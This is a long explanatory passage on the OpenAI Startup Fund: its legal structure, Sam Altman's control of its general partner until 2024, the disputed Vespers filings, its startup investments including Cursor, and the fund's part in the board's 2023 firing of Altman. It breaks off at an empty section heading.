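# The OpenAI Startup Fund and Sam Altman's ownership of it

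## What is the OpenAI Startup Fund, and what did it mean that Sam Altman owned it?

The OpenAI Startup Fund is a venture capital fund, which pools investors' money to buy stakes in young companies. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced it in May 2021, and the fund has since backed companies that build on artificial intelligence, such as the legal-software firm Harvey. Microsoft and other outside investors supplied the capital. OpenAI neither invested in the fund nor owned it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was the legal owner until a filing in March 2024, when control passed to Ian Hathaway, who had been a partner in the fund from the start. OpenAI says Altman never put money into the fund and never stood to profit from it.

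Altman owned the fund only in a loose sense. He held the right to run it, which is different from owning the money in it, and much of the confusion about the arrangement comes from mixing up the two.

### The launch in 2021

On the day of the announcement, VentureBeat reported a $100 million fund, managed by OpenAI, with investment from Microsoft and other partners. Altman promised "big, early bets" on a small number of companies, probably no more than ten. The fund would look for early-stage startups in fields where AI could bring major change, such as health care, climate change and education. Besides cash, the chosen companies would receive early access to future OpenAI systems, help from OpenAI's staff, and credits on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI therefore supported the fund with its name, staff and technology, though it contributed no capital.

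OpenAI was then a nonprofit with a "capped" for-profit subsidiary. According to OpenAI's (2025) answer to a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk, the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, whose investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Altman ran the subsidiary and sat on the nonprofit's board.

The fund was announced before it legally existed. Its legal entities date from July 2021, and its count of money raised starts on October 29. The management company joined the SEC's register of advisers on December 20, according to *OpenAI Startup Fund Management, LLC*, a profile by the data vendor FINTRX. These different dates are why some accounts put the launch in May 2021 and others at the end of the year.

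### How the fund is built

A venture fund is normally a limited partnership, and its investors are the limited partners (LPs). Each LP promises a sum, called a commitment, and pays it in instalments as the fund finds companies to invest in. LPs can lose no more than their commitment, and in exchange they give up any role in running the fund.

The general partner (GP), usually a small company set up by the fund's managers, runs the fund. It picks the investments, signs the contracts and votes the fund's shares, so whoever controls the GP controls the fund, even if they have no money invested in it. The GP is also liable for the fund's debts. It normally receives carried interest, a share of the profits that is commonly 20%. A separate management company employs the staff, deals with the SEC as the fund's adviser and usually collects an annual fee.

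OpenAI Startup Fund I, L.P. is the partnership that holds the OpenAI fund's investments. Its general partner is OpenAI Startup Fund GP I, L.L.C., and the management company is OpenAI Startup Fund Management, LLC. All three are Delaware entities. OpenAI confirmed in its court answer that the management company was formed on July 16, 2021, and the other two on July 28.

Altman was at the top of the fund's management. On May 24, 2023, the fund amended its Form D, the notice that a private fund files with the SEC when it raises money, to list Altman as "Manager of the General Partner", according to *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a post in Nongaap Investing's newsletter on corporate governance. *OpenAI's $86 billion valuation isn't even part of Sam Altman's fortune* (Massa and Galpotthawela, 2024) cites regulatory filings in which Altman owned more than 75% of the fund. That figure most likely describes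 Altman's stake in the management company, since outside investors had supplied the fund's capital and, by OpenAI's account, Altman had supplied none. Form ADV, the SEC form for fund advisers, asks an adviser to list its own owners by percentage band, and the top band is 75% or more.

In an ordinary corporate venture fund, the parent company puts up the cash and owns the general partner, so the gains return to the parent and its board can replace the managers. OpenAI neither invested in the Startup Fund nor owned its general partner. Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) pointed out that outside limited partners are unusual but not unknown in a corporate fund, and that this fund differed from others because neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit owned it. Altss' *OpenAI Startup Fund*, another vendor's profile, likewise lists Microsoft and other OpenAI partners as investors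 and notes that OpenAI is not one.

Little of this was visible from outside. Altman once called the fund a "corporate venture fund". Clark wrote in The Information's *OpenAI Dangles Perks and Early Access to Win Investments in AI Startups* that OpenAI itself had invested in at least 16 companies through it. Reuters reported in *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*, carried by the Inquirer, that Altman had raised the money from the outside partners and made the investment decisions, while the fund was marketed much like a corporate venture arm. The fund also had close practical ties to OpenAI. FINTRX lists the management company at 1455 3rd Street in San Francisco, which is also OpenAI's address, and when Musk sued, the same lawyers represented Altman, OpenAI and eleven entities of the fund family.

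An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to start the fund quickly, that the easiest way to do so given its structure was "to put it in Sam's name", and that it had always meant this to be temporary. The spokesperson did not say what about the structure made other arrangements harder.

### Control and profit are separate rights

The fund has not published its terms, but a hypothetical example shows what the general partner could earn. Suppose the fund sells all its holdings for $150 million more than its investors paid in, and the general partner is entitled to the customary 20% of the profit. The limited partners would get their capital back plus $120 million, and the general partner's side would get $30 million, even if it had invested nothing.

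The people on the general partner's side would divide the $30 million under a private agreement, so it would not automatically go to the person who controls the general partner. Such an agreement can give one person every vote and none of the profit, and OpenAI says Altman had legal control without any financial interest. Its spokesperson Steve Sharpe told Massa and Galpotthawela in early 2024 that Altman had not invested in the fund and would not profit from its gains. When control changed hands a few weeks later, OpenAI repeated to Axios, in a statement that Quartz reprinted, that the original set-up had involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam".

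OpenAI has taken a similar position in court. Musk's complaint alleged that Altman controls the main fund and "stands to personally profit" from its ties to OpenAI, and OpenAI's full answer was "Denied." This carries more weight than a remark to the press because a lawyer who signs a court paper has to have grounds for it. But the complaint made both claims in one sentence, in the present tense, and OpenAI replied in April 2025, a year after Altman had given up control. The denial would be correct even if only the first claim were false, and it leaves open what rights Altman held between 2021 and 2024.

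No document made public so far shows who receives the carried interest, and OpenAI has said only who does not. Form D and the ownership schedule of Form ADV don't require a general partner to disclose how it divides its profits. The partnership's agreements would show this, but they are private. The money could go to Hathaway and the investment staff, to OpenAI, to the nonprofit, or to nobody if the fund charges no carried interest.

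Controlling the fund has value even without profit, because whoever controls its general partner decides which startups get money and early access to OpenAI's systems. That person keeps this power until someone has a legal right to take it away. Axios raised the possibility that Altman could have kept the fund if OpenAI's board had not reversed its November 2023 firing of him. It asked whether any contract would have prevented this and got no answer.

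### How large the fund is

By May 2023 the fund reported about $175 million in commitments, up from $100 million at launch. Everything Startups' *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a vendor's page, dates the increase to December 2022. Ithildin's *OpenAI Startup Fund SPVs*, a machine-compiled guide to the fund's SEC filings, gives the exact sum as $175,250,000.

The fund's investors other than Microsoft are mostly unknown, and their number is unclear. The amended Form D of May 2023 lists 14 investors, but Nongaap Investing found 742 beneficial owners reported on the Form ADV as of March 30 that year. Some of the 14 may be pooled vehicles with many investors of their own. But according to Ithildin, the fund relies on section 3(c)(1) of the Investment Company Act, which generally allows no more than 100 beneficial owners. The 742 figure is hard to reconcile with that limit unless most of those people fall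 outside the legal definition or the number is a mistake.

The fund reported more than $325 million in gross assets in a 2024 SEC filing, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. This is a different measure from the previous figure, and it appears to be the latest Form ADV figure available. Vendors that track the management company offer nothing newer, and Altss lists the company's assets as undisclosed.

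Gross asset value is the estimated value of a fund's holdings plus the money investors have promised but not yet paid, so subtracting $175 million in commitments from $325 million in gross asset value does not give the fund's profit. For example, a hypothetical fund with $175 million in commitments has collected $100 million and spent it all on startups, and its managers now value those stakes at $250 million. Adding the $75 million that investors still hold gives a gross asset value of $325 million, yet the fund has sold nothing and has no cash to pay out.

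The $150 million gain in that example is an estimate, typically based on the price a later investor paid for a few shares in each company, and it can shrink or disappear before anyone sells. "Gross" also means before subtracting debts or unpaid fees. Carried interest is usually due only once a fund has sold holdings at a profit, so a gross asset value of $325 million does not show that anyone on the general partner's side has earned any money. It does suggest that the stakes had risen considerably in value by early 2024, and that a right to 20% of the gains would have been valuable.

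### The special purpose vehicles

From February 2024, the fund's managers also raised money through special purpose vehicles (SPVs). An SPV is a separate legal entity that pools investors' money, usually for a single investment. Managers tend to use one when they can buy more of a company than the main fund can afford, or when some investors want to put more money into it. Each of the fund's SPVs has its own general partner and files its own Form D, which does not have to name the company the money is for.

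The amounts and signatures below follow Ithildin. The formation dates for the first four are ones that OpenAI confirmed in court.

| Vehicle | Formed | Raised | Hathaway signed as |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPV I | December 5, 2023 | $10 million | Managing member of the general partner |
| SPV II | April 4, 2024 | $25 million | Manager of the general partner's managing member |
| SPV III | April 4, 2024 | $5 million | Same as SPV II |
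| SPV IV | May 9, 2024 | $44.9 million | Same as SPV II |
| SPV V | November 2024 | $44.3 million | Same as SPV II |
| SPV VI | July 2025 | None at first filing, August 2025 | Same as SPV II |

The first five add up to $129.2 million, or about $304 million with the main fund. Everything Startups gives about $114.2 million for the same five vehicles, but the higher total is better, and the gap probably comes from a revision to SPV II's size. VCPost's *OpenAI Startup Fund Secures Additional $5 Million in Latest Funding Round* (2024) had SPV II at $15 million, in line with the first reports. The SEC's *Form D* (2024) record for SPV II is dated April 25, but its *Form D/A* (2024) record, for an amended notice, followed on November 20, and Ithildin lists SPV II at $25 million. Using the old $15 million and leaving out the small SPV III gives exactly $114.2 million.

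For the question of ownership, the signatures matter more than the sums, and Altman's name is on none of these notices. The SEC's *Form D* (2024) record for SPV I was filed on February 2, 2024, so Hathaway was already signing for a general partner in the fund family eight weeks before Altman gave up the main fund. By then, OpenAI's managers could evidently set up a new vehicle without Altman's name, but removing him from the main fund took longer.

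### The "Jacob Vespers" filings

For some months in 2023, California records listed someone other than Altman as manager of the fund's general partner, OpenAI Startup Fund GP I. An April 3 filing with the California Secretary of State replaced the manager with Vespers Inc., whose chief executive was a Jacob Thomas Vespers. Nongaap Investing, which brought the filings to light, found that Vespers Inc. was created that same day. The general partner's address changed from OpenAI's San Francisco office to one in Irvine. A month later, Vespers Inc. described its business as "Assistive Intelligence Services" and listed an apartment in a Santa Ana affordable-housing complex as its own address. On August 16, another filing restored the San Francisco address and removed Vespers.

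OpenAI called the documents "fabricated" and said "Vespers does not exist", but did not elaborate, Rafieyan (2024) reported for Business Insider in *Filings from 2023 list Jacob Vespers as OpenAI Startup Fund's manager*. A summary of the same investigation, Best of AI's *A seemingly fake person was running OpenAI's $175 million startup fund* (2024), adds that the spokesperson Madhav Dutt said OpenAI had known nothing of the filing until a journalist asked about it in July 2023. According to Best of AI's digest of a Futurism article, OpenAI did not report the matter to the authorities at the time. It is hard to understand why, if the company believed a stranger had put a false name in charge of a $175 million fund, and no explanation from OpenAI has surfaced.

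The newsletter Nongaap Investing speculated that Vespers Inc. was a front company, perhaps designed with the help of AI, that held the general partner for a few weeks so that someone could carry out transactions without Altman's name on them. Its evidence is circumstantial. A separate OpenAI-linked entity reported raising about $500 million for a sale of employees' shares in the same month. The fund's management company had a retirement plan with five members and $31,985 in assets, yet its filing showed a $441 million bond, a form of insurance against theft from the plan. The names of the Vespers directors also recur, with small changes, across a cluster of other companies with the same addresses.

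The newsletter identifies no payment that Vespers Inc. made and no contract that the company signed on the fund's behalf. A typing error would explain the bond about as well as a hidden fortune would. The recurring names suggest, if anything, one outsider who habitually registers companies. The author concedes that Altman and the others at the fund may have had no idea, and ends by wondering whether the whole theory is a hallucination.

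The dates favour OpenAI's account. On May 24, 2023, while California's register still listed Vespers as the fund's manager, the fund told the SEC that Altman was its manager. The register changed back in August, a few weeks after the journalist's call. This is roughly what one would expect if a stranger had sent in a false form and nobody at the fund had noticed. Such a filing is possible because many states do not fully check whether the people who sign company filings are real, according to a Wired investigation cited by Nongaap Investing. It is still unknown who sent the form or why.

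## What has the fund invested in?

The fund has mostly bought stakes in young companies that sell AI software to a particular profession or build robots. Altman had expected to back about ten companies, but the fund passed that number within two years. Incubator List, a startup database, listed 22 investments by June 2026, including ten that the fund led. A lead investor negotiates the price of a funding round and usually buys the largest share of it.

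Such counts are rough, partly because databases mix the fund's investments with OpenAI's own. F4 Fund's *OpenAI Startup Fund Research*, for example, includes OpenAI's direct investment in Merge Labs in January 2026.

### What a startup gets besides money

Early access to OpenAI's systems, one of the benefits Altman promised at the launch, can be worth more than the cash. A company that tests a model months before its release can design a product around it and start selling while its rivals are still learning what the model can do. Microsoft later let founders affiliated with the fund, and with several other investors and accelerators, try its Azure clusters of scarce AI chips in a private preview.

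OpenAI has published no scoring system for applicants. Its 2022 page on the fund described a dedicated team with expertise in investing, machine learning and engineering, including some of OpenAI's leaders and technical staff, and invited startups to email. The page mentions Microsoft only as an investor, and limited partners normally have no say in what a fund buys. When the fund launched, however, the analyst Alex Norton assumed that Microsoft had a seat on the selection committee. He said in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches $100M AI Startup Fund to Propel New Ideas in AI* (2021) that whoever held it would influence which AI technologies succeeded.

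According to The Information, the fund's strategy could tie a generation of startups to OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud. The fund does not require companies to build on OpenAI's technology, according to Everything Startups. But a startup that has spent a year adapting its product to one supplier's models has a good commercial reason to stay with that supplier.

### The Converge accelerator

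Converge was the fund's accelerator, a short programme of teaching and advice for very young companies. *OpenAI Unveils $10M Startup Accelerator 'Converge'* (2022), a Voicebot article, described a five-week course between December 5, 2022 and January 27, 2023, with a break for the holidays. About ten companies would each receive a $1 million equity investment from the fund, early access to models, workshops and office hours. The course was mostly remote, with everyone meeting in person in the last week.

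The Information counted ten investments through this first round. At $1 million each, they would total less than 6% of the $175 million that investors eventually committed, so Converge accounts for many of the fund's companies but little of its money.

The second round, Converge 2, had looser entry rules. It required no AI experience, whereas the first had focused on teams already working with AI, McKay wrote in *OpenAI Startup Fund Announces Second Converge Startup Cohort*. Applicants sent their names, a one-line description of the company, links to their social profiles and a 30-second video, VentureBeat reported, and they did not have to use OpenAI's products. The fund planned to choose 10 to 15 companies, again at $1 million each, for a six-week programme from March 11 to April 19, 2024. The programme would take four to six hours a week, with the first and last weeks in San Francisco.

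It is unclear whether Converge 2 took place. On the day it was due to start, an applicant opened a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *What Ever Happened to Converge 2?* The applicant said that OpenAI had named the first cohort six days after applications closed but had named nobody this time. Others had heard nothing either. One participant guessed that the organisers had received too many applications to handle. Another wondered about the change in the fund's control, which passed to Hathaway during the scheduled programme. But Hathaway had run the accelerator, according to The Decoder, so the handover is a weak explanation for the silence.

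Converge has probably lapsed. A May 2026 listing on Granted AI, a grant directory, still gave the 2024 dates and included no later cohort. OpenAI now runs a programme called Grove for people who do not yet have a company or even an idea. OpenAI (2026) offered about fifteen participants five weeks of workshops and mentoring, and said that Grove "is not a startup accelerator". The announcement does not offer investment or mention the fund.

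It is also hard to tell which companies were in the first cohort. The Business Dive's *Everything You Need To Know About OpenAI Startup Fund* lists several of the fund's smaller holdings, including the bookkeeping service Kick, the chip company Atomic Semi, Qqbot and Milo, but does not indicate which of them went through Converge.

### The main investments

The table shows the first announced funding round in which the fund invested in each company. Each amount is the total raised from all investors in that round. A seed round is a company's first substantial funding, and Series A, B and C rounds follow as it grows.

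| Company | Date | Whole round | Fund's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descript | November 2022 | $50 million Series C | Led |
| Harvey | November 2022 | $5 million seed | Led |
| Speak | November 2022 | $27 million Series B | Led |
| 1X Technologies | March 2023 | $23.5 million Series A2 | Led |
| Anysphere (Cursor) | October 2023 | $8 million seed | Led |
| Ambience Healthcare | February 2024 | $70 million Series B | Co-led with Kleiner Perkins |
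| Figure AI | February 2024 | $675 million Series B | Joined |
| Physical Intelligence | March 2024 | $70 million seed | Joined, though reports named OpenAI |
| Thrive AI Health | July 2024 | Undisclosed | Founding backer with Thrive Global |
| Adaptive Security | April 2025 | $43 million Series A | Co-led with Andreessen Horowitz |
| Valthos | October 2025 | $30 million | Joined |

### Software and professional tools

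Descript makes an audio and video editor that transcribes recordings and lets users edit them by changing the text. Deleting a sentence from the transcript cuts the matching audio and video. Descript was about five years old and raising its Series C when the fund invested, which is late for a fund that says it focuses on early-stage startups. Descript has since added Underlord, an AI assistant that makes edits from written instructions.

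Harvey, a much younger company, makes software that drafts, reviews and researches legal documents for law firms and companies' legal departments. Its founders, a lawyer and an AI researcher, say they first contacted OpenAI with an unsolicited email in 2022, after testing GPT-3 on tenants' legal questions. By December 2025, investors valued Harvey at $8 billion. It started with OpenAI's models but added models from Anthropic and Google in 2025, so the fund's early stake did not secure OpenAI an exclusive customer.

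Speak's app teaches languages through spoken conversation with an AI tutor that corrects the learner. In December 2024 the company raised $78 million at a valuation of $1 billion, in a round led by the venture firm Accel.

Two of the investments are in health. Ambience Healthcare's software listens to medical appointments, with the patient's consent, and drafts the clinical notes and billing codes that doctors would otherwise type afterwards. The company raised a further $243 million in July 2025 from investors that again included the fund. The other investment is Thrive AI Health, which, unusually, the fund helped to create. Altman and Arianna Huffington, the founder of the wellness company Thrive Global, announced it in July 2024 as an AI coach for sleep, food, exercise, stress and social life. Neither backer disclosed the amount invested. In January 2026 OpenAI launched its own health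 service, ChatGPT Health, which answers many of the questions that such a coach would handle.

### Robotics

1X Technologies, which makes humanoid robots, began in Norway as Halodi Robotics. Tech.eu reports that 1X raised €22 million from all investors in its 2023 round, which matches the company's dollar figure, and lists 1X as the fund's only European investment. 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a $20,000 household robot, and planned the first deliveries for 2026.

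Crediting the fund with a company's entire funding round is misleading. Figure AI, for example, raised $675 million in February 2024 at a $2.6 billion valuation from the fund, Microsoft, Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and others. Bloomberg reported before the deal that OpenAI would invest $5 million, less than 1% of the total.

Alongside the round, Figure and OpenAI agreed to develop AI models for humanoid robots together. Two weeks later Figure showed a robot that used an OpenAI model to talk with a person about the objects in front of it, while Figure's own neural networks moved its hands. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, ended the partnership after about a year, in February 2025, saying that Figure had made a breakthrough with its own models and that a robot maker could not outsource its AI. Figure presented those models as Helix later that month. OpenAI had meanwhile begun to rebuild its own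 robotics team. In September 2025 Figure announced new funding at a valuation of $39 billion.

Physical Intelligence makes software for robots rather than the robots themselves. It trains general-purpose models meant to control many kinds of robot, so that a manufacturer would not need a separate system for every task. News reports on its 2024 funding rounds named OpenAI as an investor but did not always specify the fund, so the fund's investment is less certain than those in 1X and Figure. In November 2025 the company raised $600 million at a valuation of $5.6 billion.

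### Security and biosecurity

The fund's best-known investments of 2025 address harms that AI makes easier to cause. Adaptive Security trains companies' staff to recognise fraud that uses AI. It sends them realistic fake attacks, such as a phone call that imitates their chief executive's voice, and records who falls for them. The company raised another $81 million in December 2025.

Valthos works on biosecurity, which means preventing and responding to dangerous outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate. Its software analyses biological data for signs of a threat and is meant to help researchers update drugs and vaccines as a pathogen changes. Its other named backers were Lux Capital and Founders Fund. A month later, a second biosecurity startup, Red Queen Bio, announced a $15 million seed round led by OpenAI itself, so that stake is not one of the fund's holdings.

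OpenAI has reason to care about both fields, because its own models could help a fraudster or someone trying to make a pathogen. The two companies sell defences to the people and institutions that would have to deal with an attack, but they don't make the models themselves safer.

### Cursor as customer and competitor

Anysphere makes Cursor, a program in which software developers write code with help from AI. The company is the clearest example of how one of the fund's investments can also be OpenAI's customer and rival.

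The fund led the $8 million seed round of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, in October 2023, according to The AI Corner's *SpaceX just offered $60 billion for Cursor*. Cursor was already buying access to OpenAI's models and passing it on to developers. If Cursor won more users, OpenAI could sell more access and the fund's shares would rise in value. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, told tbreak that the company was among OpenAI's first users and had "trusted their platform to be neutral infrastructure for our business".

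Cursor's suppliers then started selling coding tools directly to developers. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both carry out whole programming tasks instead of suggesting the next few lines. According to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, this pushed Cursor to declare a state of emergency and focus on training its own model. Moneywise reported that Codex had meanwhile passed four million active users. When a developer moved from Cursor to Codex, OpenAI now gained a user at the expense of a company that the fund had backed.

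Some investors thought OpenAI would resolve the rivalry by buying Cursor, according to Fortune (2026). But in April 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, agreeing to pay $10 billion for their joint work if it didn't, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). SpaceX had by then merged with xAI, Musk's AI developer and a competitor of OpenAI. The purchase closed on August 14, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

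Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff date of November 12 and said Cursor would receive no new models before then. OpenAI argued that it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract under Musk and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The Cursor contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership.

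IDC (2026), a market research firm, judged that the decision would also strengthen OpenAI's own product, Codex, by removing a leading rival with built-in access to OpenAI's models. But OpenAI kept supplying Cursor after Codex became a competitor, and gave notice only once Musk's company owned Cursor. This timing supports OpenAI's stated reason, though it does not rule out the commercial one. The damage to Cursor may be modest, since Cursor says OpenAI's models account for only about 5% of its users' traffic.

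Since OpenAI had no capital in the fund, any gain from the $60 billion sale belonged first to Microsoft and the other limited partners.

### What the fund has earned

No reliable figure for the fund's returns is public. The fund does not disclose how much it paid for each stake, what it still owns or how much it has returned to its investors. It reported $325 million in gross assets in 2024, before the Cursor sale, but that figure does not measure profit.

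Most of the fund's publicly known gains are unrealized. If the fund did put $5 million into Figure at a valuation of $2.6 billion, that stake would be worth less than $75 million after the valuation rose to $39 billion, because Figure also issued new shares to later investors. Incubator List recorded only one completed exit by June 2026, probably Class Companion, an education company that F4 Fund says Panorama Education bought in April 2025.

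Cursor is the exception, because a buyer did pay for it. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, called the deal the largest acquisition ever of a venture-backed startup, leaving aside SpaceX's merger with xAI. At the price of $60 billion, a 0.3% stake in Anysphere, Cursor's maker, would have brought in $180 million, slightly more than investors had committed to the main fund. Because the fund led the seed round, it may well have owned more than that, but later rounds diluted its share, and it could have sold some of its shares before 2026.

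The venture firm BoxGroup, another early backer of Cursor, invested $750,000 and had an exit of about $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). BoxGroup's result depends on when it bought and how much it kept, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the fund's.

Anysphere's investors received SpaceX stock instead of cash, according to The Decoder. If the OpenAI Startup Fund still held its Anysphere shares in August 2026, it became a part-owner of Musk's company, and its final return depends on SpaceX's share price until it sells the stock or distributes it to its investors.

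## What did the board know, and what part did the fund play in Altman's firing?

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it. Four of the six directors had voted to fire him the day before: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. More than 700 of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive five days after he was fired. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

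The board gave no examples and did not mention the Startup Fund. The fund's role came out later, mainly through Toner and Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed dozens of people involved for her 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*.

### How directors found out

In Hagey's account, as summarized in TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a director overheard someone mention the fund at a dinner party in the summer of 2023, and directors later discovered that Altman personally owned it. Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that it took months to get that answer. The directors therefore probably learned who owned the fund in the late summer or autumn of 2023, more than two years after its launch and shortly before they voted to fire Altman.

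Summaries of Hagey's account differ on what worried the directors. Al-Sibai writes that the fund was allegedly not paying its intended investors, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says the problem was that OpenAI's investors saw none of the profits. The second version makes more sense, because OpenAI's investors could easily have assumed that a fund named after OpenAI would earn money for the company. It could not, because OpenAI owned no part of it.

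OpenAI's executives first told the directors that the arrangement was a temporary tax measure, and later said that it had been faster to set the fund up that way. OpenAI also told Axios in early 2024 that speed was the reason. Altman returned to the tax explanation in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. "I temporarily held the gp position," he said, according to Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge. He said that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that giving the position to anyone else would have had "adverse tax consequences".

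Both explanations could be true. Speed might explain why an individual, rather than OpenAI, held the general partner, and tax might explain why that individual was Altman. But neither explains why he didn't tell the board. The arrangement also lasted about two years and eight months, which is long for something described as temporary.

### Could the board have known earlier?

The fund was never a secret, and from late May 2023 any director could have found Altman's name on its Form D in the SEC's database. Before mid-August, however, a director would have found Jacob Vespers's name in California's company register.

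The directors had little reason to search public filings, since OpenAI had presented the fund as one it managed itself. A filing is also a poor substitute for telling the board, because directors rely on the chief executive to bring them anything unusual and don't normally check government databases to learn who owns a fund that carries their organisation's name.

Some directors may have known more than others. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both sat on the board and worked with Altman every day. If the executives chose Altman because he alone had no equity, as his testimony suggests, one or both of them may have heard about the arrangement when it was made. This is an inference that no public testimony confirms. If it is right, Toner's statement that Altman did not inform "the board" is too broad, but her complaint still holds for the directors who did not work for him.

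Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd also served on the board after the fund launched, and left in 2023. No minutes or emails have surfaced showing that Altman told any of them he owned the fund. Zilis, who has children with Musk, testified at the trial about her own concerns as a director. Robertson, Lopatto and Field noted two in their live coverage: that the board had not been warned about ChatGPT, and that OpenAI might make a deal with Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Their notes on her testimony do not mention the fund.

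### Toner's statement

Toner described the board's reasons on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. "Sam didn't inform the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund," she said. She added that he had kept describing himself as an independent director who had no financial interest in OpenAI.

She also said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had repeatedly misinformed directors about OpenAI's safety processes, and that he had lied to other directors to get her removed over a research paper. Hetzner (2024) put the ChatGPT complaint in the headline of a Fortune report, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*.

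Toner's statement about the fund contains two claims, one better supported than the other. The first is that Altman did not tell the board he owned the fund. Hagey's account agrees, but her sources probably included some of the same directors, so it is not fully independent confirmation. Toner also has an interest in defending a decision that cost her a board seat. But OpenAI and Altman have had several chances to say that he did tell the board, and neither is known to have done so. The claim is very likely true, at least for the directors from outside the company.

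The second claim is that Altman meanwhile presented himself as independent and as having no financial interest. Whether the fund made this false depends on what "independent" meant at OpenAI.

### Was Altman an independent director?

Altman could not have been an independent director in the usual sense, because an independent director has no tie that could bias their judgment of the company, and he worked for OpenAI as its chief executive. US stock exchanges do not count a company's own executives as independent, though OpenAI was not listed and did not have to follow their rules. The New York Times counted only Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley as independent in a December 2023 article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser republished as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*.

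OpenAI used a narrower test based on equity. Under the structure it adopted in 2019, only a minority of directors could have financial stakes in the for-profit company, according to a Wired article republished by AIPressRoom. At the time of the firing, OpenAI said on its website that a majority of the board was independent and that independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.

Whether the six-member board met this test depended on Altman's status. Brockman and Sutskever held equity, while Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley did not. If Altman also counted as having a stake, half the board had one, and the rule allowed only a minority. The three outside directors were not a majority, so OpenAI could call most of its board independent only by including its own chief executive. This makes it believable that Altman described himself as independent, and it explains why directors would care about his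 finances.

Owning the fund did not give Altman a stake in OpenAI, however. The fund held shares in startups, and according to OpenAI he had legal control of it but no right to its profits. Even if he had been entitled to carried interest, his gains would have come from companies such as Harvey and Cursor, so he would still have passed a test that looked only at equity in OpenAI. He would have failed the broader test, because he could have made himself richer by deciding which startups received early access to OpenAI's models.

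Altman confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He has repeatedly said in public that he has no *direct* equity stake, which is consistent with having an indirect one. If he told the board that he had no financial interest of any kind, he was wrong because of his Y Combinator interest, not because of the fund. Toner's recollection is the only public evidence of the words he used with directors.

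### Why the silence could still matter

Even if Altman never stood to make any money from the fund, the board had good reason to want to know about it, because directors couldn't check whether the arrangement was harmless without knowing about it. For about two years, they had no chance to ask for the partnership agreement, confirm that Altman received no carried interest, or set a date for him to hand over control.

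Altman testified that he recuses himself from transactions with companies in which he has an interest and lets the companies' boards decide. That safeguard depends on directors knowing his interests.

Some directors also worried that Altman had used the fund to "skirt accountability from OpenAI's nonprofit governance structure", according to a New York Times report quoted by Nongaap Investing. As his employer, the nonprofit's board could give Altman orders about the fund, but it had no ownership rights over it. When the directors fired him in November 2023, the fund stayed in his name.

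The ownership was arguably an administrative detail. The fund had $175 million in commitments, while OpenAI was arranging a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Boards leave most legal paperwork to managers, and Altman may have thought of the fund as OpenAI's in every way that mattered. Toner said that Altman could always offer an "innocuous sounding explanation" for any single incident, and that the board lost trust because there were so many.

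But this paperwork was unusual because it put a fund with OpenAI's name on it in the hands of the person the board was supposed to supervise. A chief executive would normally take such an arrangement to the board before signing anything. Altman's failure to do so was a serious lapse, even if he had nothing to hide.

### How much did the fund contribute to the firing?

Accounts based on Hagey's reporting give the fund a large role in the firing. Al-Sibai traces the crisis to the discovery that Altman owned the fund. According to the notes to an interview with Hagey on the podcast Keen On America, his ownership was a significant factor in the board's distrust, and the directors came to believe they were seeing "a pattern of deliberate deception".

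Other evidence suggests that the fund played a smaller part in the firing. The New York Times article of December 2023, based on interviews with more than 25 people, does not mention the fund. It describes complaints about Altman's plans for an AI chip project, his treatment of Sutskever and his reaction to Toner's paper. According to people with knowledge of the conversations, Altman had told directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley called the claim "absolutely false". OpenAI said that Altman remembered the conversations differently.

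In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi, who thinks the board was right to fire Altman, lists the fund as one of many complaints. He considers the statement about McCauley the worst of them and enough by itself to justify the firing.

Toner's testimony at the 2026 trial is also evidence that the fund did not trigger the firing. In a recorded deposition, she said that the firing began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, and that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single action, Robertson and colleagues reported. According to The Verge, she testified that concerns from Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had materially advanced the board's own.

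The order of events reconciles most of this. The directors were already asking about the fund when Sutskever approached Toner in the autumn. What they had learned would have made them more willing to believe Sutskever and Murati, who then gave them screenshots and documents that supported a much broader case against Altman. The fund probably helped turn the board's unease into distrust, but the board might well have fired him without it.

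### What the other directors have said

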